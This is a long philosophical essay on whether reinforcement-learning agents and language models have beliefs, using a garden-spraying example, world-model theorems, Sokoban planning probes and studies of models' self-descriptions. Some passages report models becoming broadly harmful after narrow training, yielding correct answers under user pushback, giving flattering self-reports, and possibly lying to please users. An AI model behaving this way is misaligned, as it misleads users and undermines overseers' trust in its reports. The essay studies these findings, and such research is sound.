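Suppose an agent looks after plants in a simulated garden. It can either apply a substance from a blue bottle to each plant or leave the plant alone. The substance kills the plant, and the agent loses 10 points. The agent earns nothing for leaving a plant alone.

A model-free agent stores one number for each action, which is its estimate of the reward that the action brings. Researchers usually write this number as Q. After each trial, the agent moves Q part of the way towards the reward it has just received, r. If it moves Q halfway, the rule is:

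Q ← Q + 0.5(r − Q)

If Q for applying the substance starts at 0, the first penalty changes it to 0 + 0.5(−10 − 0) = −5. Q is now lower for applying the substance than for leaving the plant alone, so the agent normally leaves plants alone. But programmers usually make such agents occasionally pick a random action so that they keep learning. If two of these random picks apply the substance, its Q falls to −7.5 and then to −8.75.

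The gardener then decides that these plants are weeds, and the agent now earns 5 points for each one it kills. The substance works as before, but Q for applying it is still −8.75, so the agent still does not apply it.

| Trial with the substance | Reward | Q afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10 | −5 |
| 2 | −10 | −7.5 |
| 3 | −10 | −8.75 |
| 4 (plants are now weeds) | +5 | −1.875 |
| 5 | +5 | 1.5625 |

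The agent must try the substance twice more before Q is positive, which may take a long time because it now avoids the substance. If it acts at random on one step in ten, and then picks each action equally often, the two trials will take forty steps on average.

A model-based agent stores separately that applying the substance kills the plant and that a dead plant carries a penalty of 10 points. It calculates the value of applying the substance only when it has to choose. Once it learns that dead plants now earn 5 points, it calculates +5 for applying the substance and 0 for doing nothing, so it applies the substance at the next opportunity. It could learn about the new reward without applying the substance, for example from a plant that died of frost. The model-free agent would learn nothing about the substance from that plant, since its Q-value for applying the substance changes only when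 it does so. This test is the reverse of outcome devaluation, because the outcome gains value instead of losing it.

Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, stress that model-based and model-free methods differ in kind rather than in how fast they learn. Even with a higher learning rate, a model-free agent would need at least one trial with the weeds.

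### What the two agents could believe

The model-based agent behaves in one respect like a person who believes that a powder is poisonous. When its aim changes, its behaviour reverses, even though its stored information about the substance stays the same. The model-free agent's value of −8.75 is closer to one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. It both records that applying the substance turned out badly and steers the agent away from applying it, and the agent cannot use the record without being steered by it.

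The number also has very little content. With the same penalty, it would still be −8.75 if the substance had stained the patio or wasted the gardener's money. Shea, Krug and Tobler (2008), in *Conceptual representations in goal-directed decision making*, similarly describe animal habits as responses that outcomes merely strengthen or weaken. We have no more reason to say that the model-free agent believes the substance is harmful to plants than that it believes the substance is expensive.

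If "harmful" means bad for the agent's score, "this kills plants" describes what the model-based agent has stored better than "this is harmful" does. The substance stops being harmful in that sense when the gardener changes the rewards, but it still kills plants, and the agent's stored information about that doesn't change.

Butlin (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*. He argues that reinforcement-learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward through a model of their environment may reasonably be said to act for reasons.

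Evans would probably still object. He thought that a creature believes one food to be poisonous only if it could think the same of another food, and nothing in the example gives the agent that ability. Shea and colleagues illustrate what the agent may lack by describing a restaurant where customers order by number. The waiter writes "142" for Sichuan beef with rice and "147" for beef in oyster sauce with noodles. The chef cooks the right dishes, but no part of either number stands for beef, so he can't tell from the list how many portions of beef he needs. The gardening agent's model may consist of entries such as "situation 7, action 2, then situation 12". No part of this entry stands for poison, so the agent could not apply what it has learned to a second substance, or to the same one in a different bottle.

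### New rewards and new consequences

An agent can also adapt to new rewards without storing what each step leads to. The method that allows this, the successor representation, stores which situations the agent can expect to reach in the long run from where it is, given how it usually behaves. To find the value of a starting point, the agent multiplies the expected number of visits to each later situation by the reward there and adds up the results. (Most versions count distant visits for less, which we can ignore here.)

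Suppose the agent has to fetch the bottle before it can spray a plant. It expects fetching to lead to one sprayed plant, worth 0, and one dead plant, worth −10, so the value of fetching is (1 × 0) + (1 × −10) = −10. When dead plants begin to earn 5 points, the value becomes (1 × 0) + (1 × 5) = +5, and the agent fetches the bottle at once. *Reward Bases* notes that an agent that stores how often it expects to visit each state can easily recompute its values after any change in rewards.

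Next, suppose that the weeds become resistant to the spray, and that the agent can also pull them up by hand for 3 points. The agent spends some trials in front of weeds that someone else has just sprayed, and learns that they survive. A model-based agent combines this with its stored information that fetching the bottle leads to spraying, works out that fetching now earns nothing, and switches to pulling. The agent with the successor representation still has a record that fetching leads to one dead plant, so it still values fetching at +5 and goes for the bottle. Only a complete run, from the bottle to the surviving weed, will change this record. If the agent has fully learned that sprayed weeds survive and moves its estimates halfway each time, one run lowers the expected number of dead plants from 1 to 0.5 and the value of fetching to 2.5. This is less than the 3 points for pulling, so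 the agent then starts to pull.

| Method | What it stores about fetching the bottle | Dead plants gain value | Sprayed weeds start to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free | How much reward has followed | Needs new runs | Needs new runs |
| Successor representation | Which situations follow in the long run | Adapts at once | Needs new runs |
| Model-based | What each step leads to | Adapts at once | Adapts at once |

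An agent can therefore pass a devaluation test and still be unable to combine what it has stored with a new fact about the world. The range-of-manifestations criterion requires both abilities, since a belief's effects should vary with other beliefs as well as with desires. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a task that tests people for both. Participants learn two sequences of three items, each ending in a different reward. Researchers then swap either the two rewards or the two final items, and show participants only the later part of each sequence. Finally, participants choose between the two opening items, which they haven't seen since the swap. Someone who relied on a successor representation should adjust their choice after the rewards were swapped but not after the items were.

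Other methods blur these differences. Russek and colleagues describe agents that replay stored experiences between steps and update their values as if the events were happening again. With enough replay, an agent that chooses only by looking up stored values can end up with values close to those of a model-based agent. It would then pass both tests without new trials in the garden, if it had time for the replay. A dispositionalist may consider this enough to attribute the belief, while a representationalist would look for the belief in the stored experiences.

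### Agents with many goals

Programmers don't decide in this way what a neural network stores. When they call a network model-free, they mean that they gave it no explicit model of its environment, which leaves open what it contains after training. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, its behaviour must contain such a model. Their proof rests on these assumptions:

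- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always tell which one it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions, and the probability that an action has a given result never changes.
- Some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. (A garden where nobody could replace a dead plant would break this condition.)
- The agent always selects the same action when given the same goal and the same history.
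- Goals can be sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. Richens and colleagues showed that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch what it does can estimate P with an error of at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

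Suppose that the substance kills a plant 80 per cent of the time, and that the agent is always at least 80 per cent as successful as the best possible agent. The estimate of that probability can be wrong by up to 0.2 if the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, but only by up to about 0.06 if it can handle goals with 101.

The method is to give the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose we ask it to spray ten plants and either kill at least eight or kill fewer than eight, and that its first move shows which it is aiming for. If each spray works 80 per cent of the time, the chance of killing at least eight is about 68 per cent, so a good agent will aim for that. The chance of killing at least nine is only about 38 per cent, so if we move the dividing line from eight to nine, the agent should aim to kill fewer than nine. By finding where the agent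 switches goals, we learn that the substance kills roughly four plants in five, although the agent has never reported this.

Evans inferred from a rat's narrow behaviour that it lacked a belief, whereas the theorem by Richens and colleagues lets us infer from an agent's wide competence that it has stored information about consequences. They also proved that if an agent only has goals that it must achieve with its next action, its choices don't let us put useful limits on how probable each outcome is, even if the agent is perfect. An agent that merely avoids a penalised action has one goal and looks one step ahead, so the theorem gives us no reason to think that it has a model of anything.

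Few real agents will reach a guaranteed level of success on every goal. Richens and colleagues therefore tried a version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals however long they were trained, which breaks the last assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see their whole environment or that act partly at random, and to less general agents.

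### From a world model to a belief

Richens and colleagues say that their theorem establishes that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, not that the agent uses it to plan. They make no claim about what the agent knows.

A thought experiment shows why this caution is right. An agent that looked up its actions in an enormous table, listing the best action for every goal and every history, would meet all the assumptions, and we could work out from its choices how often the substance kills. But if the weeds became resistant, someone would have to rewrite every entry in which the substance plays a part, because there would be no single entry to correct. The agent's behaviour would vary with its goals, as a believer's does, but new information about the substance would not change it. Stich would say that the table's information about the substance was not available for inference.

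The theorem also cannot be used to identify false beliefs. It recovers how the environment really works, because the agent could not otherwise be so successful. If an agent treated a fertiliser as a poison, it would do badly at many goals that involve fertiliser, and the guarantee would no longer hold. Richens and colleagues point out that they could instead assume that the agent does nearly as well as possible according to its own model. The same method would then recover that model, including its mistakes. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which someone who doubts that it has beliefs would want proved.

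Older theorems about decision-making, such as Leonard Savage's, also derive beliefs from choices. They show that an agent with consistent enough preferences acts as if it were maximising some measure of value given some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to fit such beliefs even to an agent that acts purely at random. Wilder, in an essay on the psychology of language models, similarly argues that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing bizarre enough beliefs and preferences. He concludes that attributing beliefs is useful only if we hold the agent to some standard of what it ought to believe, given its information. Success at many goals is a demanding standard of this kind, and the random agent would fail it.

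### Plans in a box-pushing game

To find out whether a network uses predictions about the world, we can look for them inside it. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player moves around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. A careless push can leave a box stuck and make the puzzle unsolvable, so it helps to think ahead. The network had no explicit model of the game, but researchers already knew that networks of its type played better when given extra time before the first move, which suggested that they might be planning.

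Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the results influence what it does. To look for such plans, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on the network's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board, so the information was probably already in the network rather than computed by the probes.

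When the researchers displayed these predictions for the whole board, they saw paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network began with a short, blocked route and replaced it with a longer one that worked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps.

They then tried to change the agent's plans by altering the network's activity. In levels with a short route and a long route to the same place, they made the network represent the short route as one the agent would never take, and added a signal for the first step of the long route. Depending on which of the network's three layers they altered, the agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, compared with about 30 per cent when they added random signals of similar strength. When they tried to redirect a box instead of the agent,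 they succeeded in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random signals.

This is strong evidence that the predictions guide what the agent does. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples that look like evaluation. Bush and colleagues leave open whether networks in general learn to plan in any kind of environment.

It is less clear that the predictions are beliefs. The first probe reads where the agent is going to move, which is more like an intention than a belief about the world. The second is closer to reading a belief, because it reads what will happen to the boxes, though only as a result of the agent's own pushes. Bush and colleagues also show the network forming plans in levels where walls appear and disappear, so its predictions can take new facts into account. But in all these levels the agent has the same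 aim, to get the boxes onto the targets. A person who understood how boxes move could also use this knowledge to block a rival's path or make the puzzle unsolvable. Testing whether the network could do this would require giving it a new aim without retraining it, and it has no input for that.

### Models that describe choices they were trained to make

Language models do have such an input, and they can also put what they have learned into words. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to imitate example choices between a risky option and a safe one. Each model's examples always picked the same type of option, so a model might learn, for example, to prefer a 50 per cent chance of a large sum to a smaller sum for certain. According to Wang, Engels and colleagues in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), the training data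 did not label the risky option. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained on risky choices answered "Risk-seeking" when the researchers asked for its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B. They asked it questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" and had it rate its taste for risk from 0 to 100. They classified every answer as self-aware, even when the training had adjusted only a very small addition to one layer of the network. They classified about 85 per cent of answers as self-aware when the model had been trained to write insecure code.

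A trained tendency therefore appeared in both the model's choices and its statements, although the training had covered only the choices. Evans's rat does nothing comparable. But Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Interpretability* that this has two possible explanations. The model may have some access to its own tendencies and report what it finds. Or the training that made it choose risky options may also have made it describe itself as risk-seeking, without the description depending on the choices.

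Wang and colleagues' results favour the second explanation. They trained another model, Gemma 3 12B, on the same kind of choices and found that the training roughly amounted to adding one fixed pattern of activity to the network, whatever the input. For the model trained on safe choices, this pattern was associated with words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a general representation of risk or safety, and that the training simply pushed it in that direction. This would affect both its choices and its descriptions of itself.

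*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* draws the opposite conclusion from the same finding. It holds that the self-descriptions require privileged access to the model's internals, and takes the success of a fixed pattern as a sign of an introspective mechanism. This inference seems premature. If the pattern makes a model more likely to mention risk whatever the subject, the model might call other people and other models risk-seeking too. A model reporting its own tendency would apply the description only to itself.

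Plunkett and colleagues' own experiment is harder to explain by a single push. They invented 100 characters, each of whom makes one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chooses between flats by looking at five features, such as ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights from −100 to +100 for how much each feature mattered. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character and never showed the models the weights.

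The models then made new choices as each character, and the researchers estimated the weights the models were actually using from these choices. In separate conversations, the models stated how heavily they were weighing each feature. The correlation between the stated and estimated weights was 0.54 for one model and 0.50 for the other, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Without the training, the correlations were only 0.10 and −0.01, so the trained models were not relying on common sense about flats. Training them to report the weights for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to about 0.75. A single general push towards a concept such as risk could hardly encode 500 separate random weights.

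### How far models can describe themselves

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on whether models' descriptions of themselves can be trusted. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) examines models that became broadly harmful after training on a narrow task. These models described themselves as more harmful than before, then as less harmful after further training made them behave better. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent in models trained on code.

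Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested twelve models that had not had this kind of special training. In one set of tests, they measured how often each model gave up a correct answer when the user pushed back, for each of many school and university subjects, and asked the model to predict these rates. They did the same with other behaviours in eight more sets of tests. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour.

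When the models saw the exact test questions, the correlation between what they said about themselves and how they behaved rose to 0.24. It was higher, at 0.28, when they were asked about capable AI agents in general. The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better still, at 0.35. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models mostly have a theory of how AI assistants behave. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering.

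The two results are compatible. Training that shifts a model's whole character changes both its behaviour and its descriptions of itself, so comparing the model before and after training shows a change in both. It is much harder for a model to identify the subjects on which it gives way more often. Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before.

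### A belief about the world?

Even if a model trained on risky choices believes that it is risk-seeking, that belief is about the model itself, and the training may not have changed its beliefs about lotteries. A gambler and a cautious saver can agree that a coin has a 50 per cent chance of landing heads and differ only in what they want. The weights in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment are also preferences. In these studies, the models report states closer to desires than to beliefs that something is dangerous or safe.

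Training can also give a model information about the world that no training example states. Wang and colleagues used a task in which the model sees the distances and directions of various cities from one with a code name such as "City 12345". No single distance identifies the city, but together they do, and a model that learns the task can name the city and answer further questions about it. However, when they trained all the layers of their model, it failed these further questions almost entirely. It did better when they trained a single layer.

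The same contrast applies to a jar of poison. If developers trained a language model only to leave a blue jar on the shelf, it might correctly say that it avoids the jar. It would have no grounds for saying that the contents were poisonous, because it would have the same reason to leave them alone if they were expensive or belonged to someone else. The developers could instead train it on choices that only poison explains, such as putting the powder from the jar down for rats, moving it away from a child, and throwing out soup that contains it. These choices would narrow down what is in the jar, as the distances narrow down the city. If the model then said that the powder was poisonous, without ever having been told so in words, its statement would be about the powder and not just about its own habits.

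## What if a system does some of the things a believer does and not others?

A language model that had learned about the blue jar from its own choices might say that the powder is poisonous and keep it away from a child, but go on recommending a soup that contains it. It would be doing only some of what a believer does. Before deciding what to call such a system, we need to know what the full set looks like. A woman who believes that the powder is poisonous will normally do all of the following:

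- Act on the belief in the light of what she wants. She locks the jar away if she has children to protect, and puts the powder down in the cellar if she has rats to kill.
- Use it as a premise. When she hears that some of the powder went into the soup, she concludes that the soup is dangerous.
- Change it in response to evidence. If a chemist tests the powder and finds only sugar, she gives the belief up.
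- Assert it sincerely when someone asks what is in the jar.
- Let it set her confidence and her bets. She would stake a good deal of money on the result of the chemist's test.
- Have certain experiences, such as surprise when a visitor eats a spoonful and stays well.

### People in whom the roles separate

Even a person's belief does not always play all six roles. Eric Schwitzgebel has written about someone who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but acts as if they are not. Suppose she is a teacher who has studied the evidence, defends this view to her colleagues and would bet on it. In class, however, she gives the hardest questions to white students, and she is surprised when a black student makes the best comment of the day. Her belief in equality seems to control what she says, infers and bets, but not what she does without thinking or what surprises her.

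The philosopher Tamar Gendler introduced the term "alief" for a kind of state that could produce such conflicts. Marcus, in *‘Belief’ and Belief*, describes it as an arational state that prompts someone to act as if she held a belief she does not hold. In his variation on one of Gendler's examples, a man is convinced that the fence at the edge of a cliff would stop him from falling. He badly wants to see the view, but he stays back because of a fear he knows is irrational. A second man also stays back, but only because he isn't sure the fence would hold. An observer who saw them both keep away from the edge would have to question them, or offer them bets, to find out which man doubted the fence.

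Aliefs can also concern poison. A woman who has just filled a clean jar with sugar and jokingly labelled it "poison" may hesitate to put a spoonful in her tea, even though she would say and bet that the jar contains sugar. Her hesitation resembles the chicken's abstaining more than it reflects anything she believes about the jar.

People with Capgras delusion insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative. This belief affects what they say much more than what they infer. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) says that they often hold it strongly but do not fit it into a wider picture of the world, such as an account of who made the replacement and why.

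### Belief as a profile

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, identifies a belief with a profile of dispositions. Some are behavioural, such as keeping the jar away from children, some are experiential, such as feeling alarm when a child picks it up, and others are cognitive, such as drawing conclusions or forming intentions. All hold only if nothing interferes, so a poisoner who doesn't warn his victim may still fit the profile. Someone who is paralysed may also count as a believer, because the paralysis explains why she does nothing.

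Schwitzgebel compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain makes her outgoing, but being an extravert consists in being outgoing. Someone with a very different brain who was outgoing in all the same ways would be just as extraverted. He calls this kind of view "superficial" because it makes a trait or a belief depend only on facts near the surface.

Schwitzgebel supports the view with an imaginary alien whose insides are as different from ours as possible. It comes across an advertisement for plaid dungarees, recoils in horror, would never buy a pair except as a joke, and thinks less of anyone who wears them. He expects most people to agree that the alien believes plaid dungarees are hideous. He thinks we should say a creature with our internal architecture but none of these tendencies lacks the belief.

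His second argument is practical. Suppose psychologists discovered that your friend Jordan had the same dispositions as your friend Trina but a different architecture, and decided that only Trina had "beliefs". You would still want to know what each would like for a birthday present and what each was quietly thinking about your new boyfriend. You would need a word for what they had in common, and that word would soon be more useful than "belief".

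Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum object that a scientific account should explain what produces the dispositions. Schwitzgebel is happy for psychologists to investigate this, but thinks the results will describe human beings, or mammals, rather than belief in general. He also denies that explaining an action by a belief commits us to a hidden inner cause. We can say a glass broke because it was fragile without knowing anything about its molecules.

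The view is hard to apply to machines because experiences are near the surface only for whoever has them. Finding out whether a computer feels surprise is at least as hard as finding out how it works inside. Schwitzgebel accepts that insisting on consciousness may come to seem "not superficial enough".

### Belief with an asterisk

To avoid waiting for an answer about consciousness, Schwitzgebel proposes a second concept, belief*, which leaves experience out. A system has a belief* if it has the right behavioural dispositions, together with cognitive ones that we can define through behaviour. He suggests that a language model would have the belief* that cyanide, say, is poisonous if it met conditions like these:

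1. When asked directly, it consistently says that cyanide is poisonous.
2. It often says so, or something consistent with it, when the fact is relevant to another question.
3. It rarely denies this, claims not to know, or denies something that obviously follows.
4. It commonly combines the fact with its other beliefs* to reach conclusions that matter for what it is about to write.
5. These tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence.

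The conditions are deliberately vague, like those for being an extravert. In March 2025 Schwitzgebel thought that language models did not generally meet them. When he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table, it first answered iron, then counted along the table and changed its answer to cobalt. ChatGPT 4.5 was inconsistent about whether it preferred waffles or eggs. But on common knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, he found models stable enough that they probably did have beliefs*. Developers have since replaced both models, so these examples are more useful for showing how to apply the conditions than for describing current systems.

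All five conditions concern what a model writes, and none requires its behaviour to change with its aims. A model that only supplied reliable information about poisons could meet them. Evans would want to know what else it could do with the information. Schwitzgebel says that one could add further conditions, and his example of a robot that assists a nurse partly meets Evans's demand. The robot has left a patient's pills in a certain drawer, and someone moves them while it is away. At pill time it goes to the old drawer, finds it empty, asks whether anybody has moved the pills, and starts a search or calls for help. At the very least, it does not hold out an empty hand to the patient, as a machine that had merely learned a route to the drawer might.

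Schwitzgebel predicts that people who work with such robots will find the asterisk too much trouble and just say "believes". He thinks this would change the meaning of the word. As he uses the word now, a robot without experiences could be a perfect example of a believer* but at best an in-between case of a believer.

### What language models represent, and what they do

Schwitzgebel's conditions concern outward behaviour, but Goldstein and Levinstein also consider what happens inside a language model. They divide the question of whether a language model has a mind into whether it has internal states that represent the world and whether it has robust dispositions to act, of the kind that beliefs and desires would explain.

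They confidently answer yes to the first question, after testing language models against five conditions that philosophers have placed on representation. A system's internal states must carry information about the world, affect what the system does, and take part in recognisable reasoning. Their structure must also mirror that of what they represent, and they must result from selection, which here is training.

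Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Probes trained on the network's internal activity nevertheless classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. The network did equally well when the researchers left out of its training all the games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, which suggests that it had not simply memorised games.

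However, a system can represent the world without having beliefs about it if its behaviour is too disorganised. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether a language model's behaviour is organised enough. They don't think it matters that a language model may only be able to produce text, since a person who could only write could still have beliefs and desires. They mention experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other either accepts or rejects the split, and a rejection leaves both with nothing. After playing the responder, ChatGPT-3 tended to make more generous proposals, as if it had learned what responding was like. The result is only suggestive, and ChatGPT-4's proposals did not change.

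Coding agents provide better evidence. They divide a task into parts, write code in several files, run tests and try something else when a plan fails. Goldstein and Levinstein find it natural to describe this in terms of beliefs about the code and a desire to meet the user's specification, but give three reasons for hesitating:

- The goals come from the user.
- The agent starts each session without any memory of the last one.
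- Training in good conduct may produce only a patchwork of tendencies that depend on the wording of the prompt, an argument they take from Raphaël Millière.

The first two reasons seem weaker than the third. An employee who repairs a program because her manager asked her to still wants to repair it. Whether an agent has lasting memory depends on how developers set it up, and the characters in the simulated town of Smallville had it. The third reason is harder to answer because a small change in wording can make a model behave quite differently, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat. An agent that works steadily on one program for hours is disposed to act in organised ways, but the same information might not guide it under other instructions.

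There are two possible replies to the problem of instability. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, so an agent playing chess need not agree with one writing poetry. On this view, it would be a mistake to ask what the model in general believes about cyanide. The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things to different people because it is lying. This could be true, but unless we have independent evidence of what the model believes, we could use it to explain away any inconsistency.

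### The roles in five cases

The table applies the six roles to the cases discussed so far. The learning agent is the model-based gardener, which stores the information that the substance kills plants.

| Role | Chicken | Rat | Person | Learning agent | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guides action as desires vary | We know only that it abstains | Yes for what a lever delivers; not shown for poison | Yes | Yes, when the rewards change | Within a task, if it has tools; less clear across prompts |
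| Serves as a premise | Not shown | In some tasks, such as finding food in a maze | Yes | Yes, in working out what an action leads to | Often, but not reliably |
| Changes with evidence | It learned from bad experiences | Yes, through experience | Yes, including what others tell her | Yes, through what it observes | Yes, within a conversation |
| Sincerely asserted | No | No | Yes | No | It makes the statement; its sincerity is in dispute |
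| Sets confidence and bets | Abstaining fits many levels of confidence | Not shown | Yes | Only if it stores probabilities | It can state a probability, but may not act on it |
| Prompts surprise or other experience | Not shown | Not shown | Yes | It may register an error, with no sign of feeling | It can write that it is surprised; whether it feels anything is unknown |

A system with more "yes" entries in its column is not necessarily a better believer. The gardener does well on the first three roles, but only for a handful of facts about one garden. A language model can make statements on almost any subject, but how far its choices match those statements has to be measured.

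### Four responses to a mixed profile

Requiring a system to fill every role of belief before it counts as a believer rules out too much, including the paralysed woman. It is more plausible that one particular role is essential. Grace Helton, whose argument Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, thinks this role is responding to evidence. She argues that believers ought to give up a belief when there is strong evidence against it, and that someone can be obliged to do only what they are able to do. So a state that a system cannot revise is not a belief. This seems to exclude language models, since their parameters stay fixed after training.

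Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a model does revise what it represents during a conversation, for example when a user corrects it. They accept that Helton's argument might still exclude the information stored in its parameters from counting as belief. Oddly, a model could then believe that the powder in the jar is poisonous, because a user had just told it so, without having any standing belief that cyanide is poisonous.

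Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirements are harder for a machine to meet. On their account, beliefs form automatically, evidence against them feels unpleasant, and they grow stronger over time if left alone. Shevlin thinks language models probably fail this test, but questions whether it is the right test for them. Insects and vertebrates detect light with different kinds of receptor cell. A biologist studying vertebrate vision will treat the vertebrate receptor as essential, while one studying vision in all animals will not. Similarly, in studying belief, we can look for what is distinctive of human belief or for something that people and machines might share.

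Schwitzgebel responds that a system with a mixed profile neither clearly believes nor clearly doesn't. The teacher is an in-between case, and no further fact about her would settle the matter. We may know exactly how she argues, marks essays and reacts in class, and still have no one-word summary of it. The response seems right for her, because either "yes" or "no" would mislead anyone who relied on it. It is less convincing when only experience is missing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that if an advanced alien species contacted us, we could plausibly know that its members had beliefs even if we weren't sure that they were conscious. Schwitzgebel could answer that we would know only that they had beliefs*, but few people negotiating with the aliens would feel that anything was missing.

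A third possibility is that such systems believe to a degree. Shevlin favours this view of language models, drawing on Andy Egan's suggestion that delusions like Capgras are halfway between belief and imagination. On this view, states vary in many ways, such as how well they respond to evidence, how freely they combine in inference and how much feeling goes with them. Ordinary human beliefs vary too, since people hold religious convictions very differently from beliefs about where they left their glasses. A language model's states would be more belief-like than a chess computer's, because they cover far more subjects and combine more freely.

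Starzak and Newen's degrees of decoupling are one such dimension. If there are several dimensions, however, there may be no overall ranking. A rat adjusts its lever-pressing to what it wants but can't assert anything, while a model that only answers questions may make assertions without adjusting its actions to any desires. To say which is the better believer, we would have to decide how much each role counts. The degree to which a state is a belief also differs from the confidence with which it is held. A Capgras patient may be completely certain, even though her state is only partly a belief.

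The last response is that "belief" names several kinds of state. *Morgan's Quaker gun and the species of belief* (Curry, 2023) distinguishes two. An attitude of belief is a pattern of tendencies that people recognise in everyday life, while a cognitive state of belief is a working part of the mechanism that produces behaviour. Curry's cats were meowing and pacing one evening because, he says, they believed it was dinner time, although dinner was an hour and a half away. He meant that they fitted his picture of how cats behave when they think it is dinner time, which includes whining and rubbing against legs but not saying that they are hungry. He was not guessing at a mechanism in their brains.

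The two kinds can occur separately. The cats might have the pattern without any mechanism that a psychologist would call a belief. Or they might have the same inner state as a hungry person but lack the full human pattern because they can't think about time. If Curry is right, Schwitzgebel and Mandelbaum have been describing different things and can both be correct. But on his account, attitudes depend on the picture the observer uses. If you and I have different pictures of how a language model behaves when it believes something, we may both be right when you say it believes cyanide is poisonous and I say it doesn't.

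Marcus also thinks that "belief" has several senses, but he divides them differently. Someone who fired a gun and says "I believed it was empty" may have been certain and wrong, or may have thought it likely and taken a chance. Marcus argues that the second kind of belief requires an awareness that one's evidence is weak, so only creatures that can reflect on what they know can have it. If a dog is reluctant to look for its bone in a yard guarded by a rottweiler, Marcus thinks we cannot tell whether it is unsure about the bone or afraid. One could test this by chaining up the rottweiler and seeing how hard the dog searches. Marcus would presumably answer that a half-hearted search shows low confidence, not an awareness that the evidence is weak.

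He extends the point to belief in general. People understand that a false belief is a mistake and can hold their own beliefs to that standard, while an animal's beliefs are only better or worse depending on whether they are true. He therefore thinks human and animal beliefs are beliefs in two different ways. He thinks this holds no matter how similar the brain processes are, just as gluing a real rat's tail to a toy rat does not give the toy a tail in the sense that a rat has one. His theory leaves open which creatures are rational. A language model can explain why a statement and its denial cannot both be true, but that does not settle whether it holds itself to that standard.

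Distinguishing kinds of belief doesn't get rid of mixed profiles. Curry allows that his cats may only "sorta" have a particular attitude, and a state could play some but not all of the roles that a psychologist assigns to cognitive states of belief. Someone who accepts his distinction still has to say that some cases are in between, or that having a belief is a matter of degree.

### Does the answer depend on why we are asking?

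Schwitzgebel recommends attributing a belief* whenever doing so is good enough for the purpose at hand. Our purpose can reasonably determine which roles count, but it doesn't affect which roles a system's states play. Otherwise, a company could advertise that its model knows which household chemicals are dangerous and then, after an accident, deny in court that the model knew anything.

When we attribute a belief to predict behaviour, the relevant roles are those that affect that behaviour. A nurse may only need to know whether the robot will go straight to the right drawer. What the teacher says she believes may be a good guide to how she will vote on a school policy but a poor guide to which student she will call on next.

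A single choice is not enough to show that someone is lying. The woman with the sugar might tell a guest that it is safe and yet be unable to eat any herself. She is not lying, because she believes what she says and her reluctance comes from an alief. If a language model called a poison safe, evidence that it was lying would include warning other users about the substance, leaving it out of recipes and drawing the right conclusions when it read that someone had swallowed it. Shevlin argues that labels such as "deceit" are appropriate for language models if they describe patterns that are stable across contexts and not one-off outputs. He points out that courts often adopt workable standards without settling the underlying philosophy, but adds that these standards may not justify the trust we place in full moral agents.

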